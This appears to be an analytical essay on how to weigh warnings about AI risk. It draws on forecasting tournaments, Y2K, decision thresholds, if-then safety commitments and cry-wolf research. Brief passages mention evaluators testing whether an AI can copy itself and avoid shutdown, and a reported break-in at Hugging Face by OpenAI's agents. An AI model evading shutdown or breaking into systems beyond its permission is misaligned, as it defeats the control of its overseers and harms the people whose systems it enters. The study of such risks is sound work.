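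Soon afterwards, one writer who shares the advocates' worries went looking for the predictions. The writer first checked several published accusations and found no specific failed forecast in any of them. The most prominent appeals of 2023 (the pause letter, a one-sentence statement on extinction signed by many leading researchers, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*) gave no dates for a catastrophe either. Hinton had said in 2023 that AI more intelligent than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that cannot be proved false before 2043. The writer then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of catastrophe that had proved false.

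No reply met that standard. People offered GPT-2, the compute thresholds, and Yudkowsky's repeated refusal to say when he expects disaster. The writer conceded that this refusal might be honest or a dodge. The closest match was an accusation that a protest group had once claimed that any model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, then removed the claim from its website. The writer could not verify this but did not find it surprising.

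The method had limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers already agreed with the writer. The standard for a failed prediction was also so strict that a campaigner could spend three years hinting that the next model might kill everyone and still pass, as long as they never gave a number. Finding no refuted predictions is poor evidence of good judgement when people rarely make predictions that events could refute. The writer did accept that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within about ten years.

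Critics also compare the fear of AI with older panics about technology. Victorian doctors speculated that railway travel caused madness, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires, with some reason, after a series of fatal accidents. The search for this report found no sign that serious people expected trains or electricity to end the world. Some members of the public did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists examined the idea and rejected it. There is no comparable expert consensus that AI poses no such danger. These differences make the comparison a bad argument against the fear of AI, but they don't show that the fear is justified.

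### Y2K and warnings that prevent what they predict

Almost no outcome can disprove a warning that has no deadline or gives the danger a low probability. A warning that people heed is even harder to judge, because their response may remove the danger. Sociologists call this a self-defeating prophecy, and the standard example is the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Commentators predicted that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Very little happened, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

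Programmers had been repairing the software for over a decade. Governments spent billions, a UN-backed centre coordinated the work between countries, and Russia and the United States cooperated to keep a glitch in their early-warning systems from causing a nuclear launch. By the end of 1999, governments were fairly confident that the repairs had worked, but the public, which had become alarmed late, was still frightened. Someone who remembers only the public mood will overestimate how worried the experts were that December.

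Few computers failed at midnight on 1 January 2000, which is what one would expect whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary. South Korea and Italy spent little on repairs and also had few failures, which critics of the programme take as proof of waste. The comparison is imperfect because those countries also used software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere, but it does suggest that some of the spending was unnecessary. It may well be that the warnings about the bug were correct but that too much money was spent on the last few per cent of systems.

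A more direct way to check a warning of this type is to test what happens when nobody intervenes. In 1998, an engineer could take an unrepaired copy of a payroll program, set its clock forward and watch whether it failed. The 1,094 confirmed flaws provide the same kind of evidence for Mythos. We can tell from them, without waiting for an attack, that serious weaknesses existed before anyone patched them. But they do not show how many attackers would have found the flaws or how much damage would have followed, so the size of the averted harm remains a guess.

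### What forecasters got wrong

Tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking many people how likely an event is by a given date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran one on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. After months of arguing in teams, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, a gap the arguments had hardly narrowed.

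By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had badly underestimated AI progress. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that it would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Across four questions about AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6 per cent.

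The sceptics are not refuted by one event happening after it was given a 9.7 per cent chance. Several misses in the same direction look worse, but they are not independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. The sceptics also did not habitually underestimate progress, since they overestimated it in some climate technologies.

In 2026 the institute looked at recent benchmark results and judged that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. This is the best evidence in the record that an expectation many people regard as sober has been biased towards calm. But this evidence concerns benchmarks. If Naam is right that models do much worse on real work than on standard tests, an expert could underestimate the scores and still be roughly right about how much AI changes offices and laboratories.

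Alarmed forecasts have erred in the other direction. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantities that could be measured had advanced at only about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The group graded its own work, so the grades may be generous, but it did publish a result that critics could use against it. Progress in 2025 was therefore slower than *AI 2027* predicted and faster than most tournament participants had expected.

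The title also misled people about what the forecasters believed. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the decisive events, but their median dates were later. In December 2025 a new version of their model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because they now expected AI to help less with AI research before then. Then in April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their own estimates more than a year earlier.

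Opponents cite such reversals as proof of guesswork, but the steady drift that Carlsmith noticed in himself would be a worse sign. A large swing followed within months by another may also be overreaction to news, which was common in the betting markets and with the cards when evidence was weak, but two revisions are too few to tell whether that happened here.

### From capability to catastrophe

People who are not worried about AI could accept every correction to their forecasts of its capabilities and hardly become more worried. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them work through each other's reasons for several weeks. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Both groups thought it about 90 per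 cent likely that AI would outperform humans very widely by then. A sceptic with the median estimate who became certain of this would raise that estimate from 0.12 per cent to at most 0.13 per cent, unless the news was alarming for some other reason.

The institute found that the disagreement did not come mainly from misunderstanding the other side or from different expectations for the next few years. The sceptics put more weight on how slowly the world usually changes and how rarely predicted disasters happen. The worried participants thought history was a poor guide to machines more capable than people. Neither group moved far towards the other. They were closer on the wider question of whether AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 per cent and the worried participants at 40.

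The years since then cannot show which group was right. If the worried group's 20 per cent were spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the chance of reaching late 2026 without a catastrophe would be about 99 per cent. Under the sceptics' figures, it would be almost 100 per cent. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. If the danger begins only when AI becomes much more powerful, as most worried people think, the ratio is even closer to 1.

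A long record of accurate forecasts on other questions could not fill the gap either. When the institute checked the answers from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimate of the long-term risk. Someone good at predicting AI test scores may be no better than others at predicting whether people will keep control of AI systems.

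The participants in the 2023 study tried to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire computing power and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

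## What is an early warning worth?

If independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and evade shutdown, the warning could be very useful as long as people had time to respond, even though it would do little to settle whether people will lose control of AI. Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm. A warning is worth the harm that people prevent by using that time, minus what they give up to act.

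### A year's notice or a week's

Suppose the manager of the water utility reads in January that criminals are using AI models to break into the type of pump controller she uses. The reports are vague, and she puts the chance of a successful attack next winter at 20 per cent. Such an attack would cost $20 million. She has time to replace the controllers, which would cost $1 million and prevent 90 per cent of the harm. Replacing them would save $3.6 million on average (0.2 × 0.9 × 20), so acting on the reports is worth $2.6 million after the cost of replacement.

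Suppose instead that she hears nothing until the police call her a week before the attack with proof of the criminals' plans. In a week she can only fill the storage tanks and hire people to turn valves, which costs $200,000 and prevents 10 per cent of the harm. The call is worth $1.8 million to her, less than the vague reports were worth, even though she is now certain. In January she cannot know whether such a call will come, so the prospect of it is worth only a fifth of that, or $360,000. If she had to choose in January between buying new controllers and relying on the police, she should buy the controllers whenever her credence in an attack is above about 6 per cent.

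The utility also uses an AI model to write its bills, and the manager sees a 20 per cent chance that it overcharges some customers. Switching it off would cost $50,000, because staff would have to write the bills by hand until the supplier sent a replacement. A clerk could instead check a sample of bills within a week for $2,000. If the model is faulty, the extra week of errors would cost $5,000 in refunds and apologies. Checking first costs $13,000 on average (2,000 + 0.2 × (50,000 + 5,000)), so she should leave the model on while the clerk checks. She should switch it off at once only if she is more than about 87 per cent sure that it is faulty.

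Her credence is 20 per cent in both cases. She should act early on the pumps because the useful response takes months, and wait on the bills because she can easily get the answer and can repay the customers.

An early warning also helps only if people can use the extra time to reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and also limits how late each advance may arrive, so that a rival does not take the lead. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving of the risk would take 2.9 months, and complying would take at least 17.2 months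 of the 30 the deadline allows.

If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the company would need over 34 months and could not keep both promises. The scenario's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A year's warning about AI may therefore be worth a great deal or very little. His model gives some reason to wait, because later research may be more productive, but a late pause cannot undo risks the company has already taken.

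### Smoke under the door

People can also use up lead time arguing about whether a warning is real. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that this would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing about the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time.

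Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish and took one another's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he cannot remember leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. But once an alarm sounds, everyone knows they can leave without embarrassment. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign until AGI exists. When the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, he took it as evidence that general learning methods were going further than expected. Others could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than it looked, as many had said of chess after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

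He also argues that experts often fail to see breakthroughs coming, even their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

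These stories undermine the inference from "I don't see how to build it" to "it is a long way off", since experts feel the same way whether the technology is near or far off. One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the correct forecast is that it will take 20 more rolls on average. The stories do not show that AGI was near in 2017, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

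Yudkowsky concludes that people who intend to act later should say exactly what they will do and when. He imagines astronomers spotting aliens who will land in thirty years. A competent government that chose to do nothing yet would have a "worked table of timed responses", he writes, and a government without one would just be procrastinating. He had noticed that people who planned to give money to his institute "next year" were often still planning to give "next year" a year later. He advises anyone who means to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing and publishing their current best plan.

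In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) tentatively accepts that the fear of looking frightened makes people less careful, but she doubts that fire alarms solve this problem or that people need anything like them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stay in their seats even though an alarm is also ringing. She thinks alarms work by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, giving a cautious person something to point to, and bringing in authorities who insist that everyone leave.

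Grace also points to dangers that people took seriously without any single decisive sign. A few scientists worried that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, others investigated, and several countries banned the chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few biologists, and some of their colleagues opposed them to the end. She therefore expects embarrassment to slow a response but not prevent it. She advises people who had decided to do nothing about AGI to correct for the pull towards calm when they read the evidence, but the absence of a fire alarm is not by itself a reason for them to act.

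Events since then partly support each of them. Tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, and Hinton now discusses human extinction on television, so talking about the danger has become much less embarrassing without a single event that everyone accepted as proof. Yet informed people read METR's report on Anthropic in opposite ways, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Embarrassment can also discourage doubt. Among friends who expect catastrophe, a doubter risks looking foolish, and the others may mistake the doubter's silence for agreement.

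### Steps that nobody can take back

Some decisions made during the lead time are easier to reverse than others. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. A builder who waits can still build later, but one who builds cannot restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a builder who does not mind risk should therefore want more than a positive average profit before going ahead. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open option value.

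A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights faces a similar choice, since it cannot recall them once people have copied them. Suppose publication would bring $10 million in benefits if the model is harmless and do $40 million of damage if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 15 per cent. Publishing now is worth $2.5 million on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40). If six months of testing would show whether the model is dangerous and cost $1 million in delayed benefits, the company could wait and publish the model only if it is harmless. Waiting is worth $7.65 million on average (0.85 × 9), over $5 million more than publishing now.

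This advantage depends on the tests being informative and on publication being irreversible. If the tests revealed nothing, the company would face the same gamble six months later with less to gain. If it could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble and limit the damage to $2 million, publishing now would be worth $8.2 million, more than waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same idea to a whole economy. Each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, after which every industry using it does damage in proportion to how powerful it has become. Some industries will by then be unable to switch back. People learn only by waiting, and each quiet year makes a disaster seem less likely. An industry should switch when

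gain this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

where μ is the current credence that there will ever be a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the lasting loss is the value of everything that being trapped would cost from then on.

It follows that industries should switch gradually, starting with those that could do the least damage. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these figures, the condition implies that after 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen to about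 8 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of industries should have switched. After 40 years, the chance is about 3 per cent and more than three quarters of industries should have switched.

If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong, and its potential benefits in the distant future are so large that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too early, because they bear only part of the damage.

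When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, the result about faster growth reverses, and a technology that improves faster should spread faster, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can become best if regulation or something else prevents misuse. They call their model a first attempt and admit that the true values of its main quantities are very uncertain. For example, they got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

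Their case for waiting also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only in use. Suppose that AI has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, that using it for one period brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that benefits in the next period are worth 90 per cent as much as benefits now. Using AI in the first period then loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3). But widespread use reveals whether the AI is harmful, so people can continue only if it is safe, which is worth 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6 × 1). Because this gain exceeds the expected loss, they should adopt AI fully at once.

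This assumes that adoption can be reversed. If it were permanent and the chance of harm were 30 per cent, the same figures would support adopting AI for only about 60 per cent of its possible uses in the first period, a more cautious start than a reversible technology would need.

Which model fits depends on the harm. Errors in bills or customer service show up quickly in use, and companies can correct them. But nobody should want to find out through use whether an AI system can help an amateur start an epidemic. That case is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, except that waiting isn't enough to learn the risk. Someone has to run tests, as the AI Security Institute did when it had Mythos attack a simulated network.

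### Cheap steps first

There are usually several precautions between ignoring a warning sign and halting everything, and each has its own action threshold. Suppose a new model will do $1 billion of harm if it can help amateurs make a pathogen. The table shows three precautions its developer can add one after another.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented if the danger is real | Action threshold |
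|---|---|---|---|
| Block questions about pathogens | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| Admit only vetted users | $60 million | $300 million | 20% |
| Withdraw the model | $120 million | $200 million | 60% |

At a credence of 5 per cent the developer should only block the questions, and at 25 per cent it should also vet users. The thresholds rise partly because each step leaves less harm for the next to prevent. Someone who considered only two options, withdrawing the model or doing nothing, would compare the full cost of $190 million with the full harm, and would withdraw the model once their credence reached 19 per cent. Much of the disagreement between alarmed and calm observers may come from overlooking the steps in between.

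A graded response works only if the developer can take each step in time. If a vetting system takes six months to build, the developer should start while its credence is still well below 20 per cent, because otherwise the system would not be ready when a worse result arrived. Regulators can also adjust in stages. Gan cites a finding by Koh and Sanguanmoo that a speed limit that adapts as people learn about a technology's dangers gives the best worst-case guarantee.

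The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, described governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, they may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in what AI can do may leave them unprepared. These are again the false alarm and the miss, except that here waiting improves the evidence while using up the lead time.

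One way to ease the dilemma is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated sign appears. Holden Karnofsky, who has advised and funded work on AI risk, set out the idea in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, it will not release the model without safeguards strong enough to prevent that. Such a promise would serve as the table that Yudkowsky asked for. Grace noted in 2021 that people who say beforehand that they will leave if the alarm rings can do so later without seeming afraid. People who write rules far from any emergency also have little reason to hide their caution.

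Commitments also let people who disagree about the danger agree on a policy. Suppose a precaution would cost $100 million and would be taken only if the sign appears. A sceptic who sees a 1 per cent chance that it ever will expects the commitment to cost $1 million on average, and may accept that to settle the disagreement. A worried person who puts the chance at 50 per cent gets a commitment to a precaution that the sceptic would have refused to take today.

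### Two precautions without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on commitments of this kind in 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, requires stronger protection for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These included filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

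In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its policy, the Preparedness Framework, and switched on the safeguards for that level. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

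Like the manager when she disconnected her pumps, each company needed only a credence high enough to justify a step with fairly small downsides, since filters aimed at a narrow set of questions leave most customers unaffected. Yudkowsky expected institutions that ignored early signs to ignore later ones too. The two decisions count against the bleakest reading of that view, because the companies acted on signs that people could still dispute. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would take a step with large downsides, such as stopping work on its best product.

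A trigger such as "we cannot rule it out" also loses its usefulness over time. People learn something new when the first model sets it off. But if every later model sets it off too, because the tests have become too easy, the trigger no longer separates a slightly worrying model from an extremely dangerous one. The developer then needs harder tests to decide whether to take the next step.

### Promises that the promiser can rewrite

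The developer usually chooses the tests, grades the results and decides whether the warning sign has appeared, while its income depends on the answer. If the sign is arguable, as Yudkowsky expects, a company can technically keep its promise by arguing that the sign hasn't appeared. The promised safeguards may also not exist when the company needs them. Keeping the promise would then mean stopping, which costs far more than the company may have expected when it made the commitment.

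Anthropic made such a promise in its first scaling policy, published in 2023. It pledged to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards. It removed this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument supports the change. Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if other companies paused too. The action threshold would be 10 per cent. If rivals carried on and soon built an equally dangerous model, the pause might prevent only $1.25 billion of harm, and the threshold would be 80 per cent. A pause could even do harm if the companies that took the lead were less careful.

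But every leading company can reason the same way about the others, so they may all continue even if each would prefer that they all stopped. The new condition also removes the pause when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A promise to pause if rivals do the same would fit the argument better, provided the companies could check on one another.

The change also makes Anthropic's remaining commitments less credible, since outsiders now know that the company may revise a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. Grace's account of fire alarms suggests that the company lacks outside rules and someone to enforce them. People leave a university building when the alarm rings partly because the university police will not let them stay, and the police have to follow rules that somebody else wrote.

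## What do false alarms cost in credibility?

Most warnings aren't enforced, so they work only if people choose to act on them, and earlier false alarms may make people less willing to do so. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in laboratories and in places that get tornadoes.

### Cancelled shocks and missing tornadoes

In experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. But calmer people do not necessarily do less to protect themselves. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment on what people do when they hear alarms. The researchers interrupted 138 students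 during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. The students tended to answer alarms about as often as they expected them to be true.

Answering alarms only as often as they prove true is a poor compromise. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an interruption, the students should answer every alarm, even when only a quarter are true. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random will miss about three out of four real emergencies.

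About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, went with 12 to 29 per cent more tornado deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. The comparison cannot prove that distrust of warnings caused the extra casualties, because tornadoes that are hard to forecast may also be hard for residents to see coming.

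Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost the opposite. They surveyed more than 4,000 adults in twelve south-eastern states and used postcodes to match them with their counties' warnings over the previous five years. On average, about 87 per cent of those warnings had been false alarms, but respondents guessed 39 per cent, and their guesses were unrelated to the true figure. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, 58 per cent expected to listen more to the next warning, although 44 per cent expected to be more critical of it.

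These results may differ partly because Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing. Someone who took shelter during several false alarms may remember more of them than a neighbour who ignored them all, which would explain the odd result without false alarms making anyone more careful. The false alarm ratio also varied little across the sample. For about 30 per cent of respondents, no warning in five years had been followed by a tornado, so the surveys could hardly detect what happens when most warnings are right. In 2015, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people and also found that they misjudged the ratio, yet fewer of them took precautions where the true ratio was higher, so people may react to a history of false alarms that they could not describe accurately.

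Most people who evacuate needlessly for a hurricane say they would do so again. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from the Warning Research Centre at University College London, Mackie (2023) writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually still respond to the next warning, but that warnings about hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time. One well-explained false alarm therefore probably does little damage to trust, though a long series of unexplained ones may do a lot.

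### Should the boy wait until he is surer?

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out what a warner should do if false alarms do reduce the response. In their version of the fable, six villagers each lose $10 of work when they turn out, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Turning out costs $60 and the wolf would cost $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. Like Grace's arithmetic for the shepherd, this assumes that the villagers come when he shouts.

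Let r be the cost of turning out divided by the value of the sheep, t the boy's threshold for shouting, and q the share of shouts that the villagers answer. Suppose that the boy is well calibrated and that every probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common. The average cost per night, as a fraction of the value of the sheep, is then

1/2 + q × r × (1 − t) − q × (1 − t²) / 2

The first term is the loss if nobody ever comes, the second is the cost of turning out, and the third is the value of the sheep the villagers save. If they always come, q is 1 and the cost is lowest when t equals r, the simple threshold. Roulston and Smith then suppose that villagers answer more shouts when the boy sets a higher standard, so that q equals t. The best threshold becomes

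t = (2r + √(4r² − 6r + 3)) / 3

or about 59 per cent when r is 10 per cent. The table gives the average cost of each policy.

| When the boy shouts | Shouts answered | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | $300 |
| Above 10%, to obedient villagers | All | $57 |
| Above 10%, to impatient villagers | 10% | $276 |
| Above 59%, to impatient villagers | 59% | $199 |

Holding back saves the impatient village $77 a night. The stakes hardly affect the best threshold. Even if turning out cost almost nothing, it would still be about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

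However, Roulston and Smith assumed for simplicity that q equals t, and they say that nobody understands the true relation well. They also varied how common confident forecasts are and how patient the villagers are. The best threshold is about 30 per cent, and cuts the cost by more than half, when r is 1 per cent, confident forecasts are common and the villagers are only mildly impatient. If confident forecasts are rare and the villagers are very impatient, raising the threshold cuts the cost by less than 5 per cent, because the villagers ignore doubtful warnings and the boy can hardly ever give a confident one. Warnings of an AI catastrophe probably resemble the second case. A warner who waited to be 60 per cent sure might never speak, or might speak too late for the warning to be useful.

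LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the advice in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in detail. Students decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 simulated winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads unsalted in a frost cost $5,000, so they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was 20 per cent or more. A computer advised them, and its threshold for recommending salt differed between groups. Some students also saw the chance of frost. LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students after excluding those who seemed not to be taking part seriously.

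| Threshold for advising salt | False alarms among such advice | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Compliance compares the students' choices with those of students who received no advice, and a value of 1 means the advice made no difference. The group with the most false alarms trusted the advice least and made the worst decisions. But among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40 per cent, the students trusted the computer but no longer followed its advice, perhaps because it missed too many frosts.

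Students did better when the advice came with the probability of frost than when it came alone. At the 20 per cent threshold, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the expected cost per night from $1,050 to $991. But in LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw a probability of about 20 per cent salted less than those who saw only a predicted temperature, although salting was worth its cost. People who warn about AI usually give low probabilities, so they have particular reason to include a recommendation.

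American tornado forecasters have tried the higher threshold. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms, but his paper with Sutter estimates that false alarms and short notice do about equal harm, and concludes that forecasters could not save lives by trading one for the other.

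### One alarm, two thresholds

People can stop responding to an alarm even if nobody is impatient or unreasonable. The shepherd thinks a wolf is 100 times as bad as turning out, so she wants an alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is at least 1 per cent. Her neighbours think it is only ten times as bad, so their threshold is 10 per cent. If a year has 100 nights when the chance is 2 per cent, 40 when it is 5 per cent and 10 when it is 30 per cent, she wants an alarm on all 150 nights, and they want one on only ten.

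If she shouts on all 150 nights, a wolf will come on about seven of them, or just under 5 per cent. Neighbours who can't tell one shout from another should then stay in bed every time, including on the ten worst nights, when they would have wanted to come, and she loses all seven flocks. If she shouts only on those ten nights, they will come and save about three flocks. So by her own figures she should stay silent on 140 nights when an alarm would have been worth raising if the neighbours answered it.

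She would do better with two calls, one for a possible wolf and one for a probable one. But she gains from the neighbours coming whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1 per cent, so she is tempted to use the stronger call on doubtful nights. That call keeps its meaning only if the neighbours check how often a wolf follows it. She could also compensate the neighbours for coming. When the chance of a wolf is 5 per cent, her net gain from an answered alarm is worth four times the effort of turning out, and each neighbour who comes has a net loss worth half that effort, so she could do this for up to eight of them.

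A legislator with other emergencies to consider may likewise ignore most of a campaigner's calls about AI without distrusting the campaigner's judgement.

### What critics say about AI warnings

Kevin Roose called AI safety advocates' loss of attention in 2024 a "crying wolf problem". He was describing listeners' reaction, which could occur even if no specific forecast had failed. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went further and declared that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted a leading model that would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and become superintelligent, but the leading companies' models were performing about equally well.

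The close race was fair evidence against one company pulling far ahead early, but weak evidence against that happening later, and *AI 2027* had placed its decisive events two years ahead. It also had no bearing on dangers that several companies could create at once. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did not prove the story Sacks attacked, but it made it look premature to conclude that the warners were wrong in general.

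Ball complains in *Prospect* that journalists accept insiders' forecasts too readily. This could damage the credibility of people who give careful warnings as well as careless ones, because the public sees both as "AI experts". Distrust of promises could also spread to warnings. If an executive predicts that AI will replace most programmers within a year and it doesn't, listeners may discount the same executive's warning about bioweapons, even though the two forecasts are largely unrelated.

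Nobody seems to have measured how much credibility AI warnings have lost. Pollsters often ask people how worried they are about AI, but using a chatbot can make someone more worried even as they trust professional warners less. No poll appears to have asked the same question about trust in AI warnings year after year, separating company executives, academics and campaigners. Without such a poll, Roose's observation remains an informed impression. Even a good poll might mislead, since the students with the 40 per cent threshold said they trusted the computer most but ignored its advice.

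### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Listeners who suspect this motive have reason to treat the warning as weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The company would issue a warning 95 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and, because of the publicity, 60 per cent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 15 per cent. Suppose an outsider with nothing to sell would issue the same warning 70 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 7 per cent of the time if it were not. The ratio would then be 10, and the outsider's warning should raise the estimate to 53 per cent.

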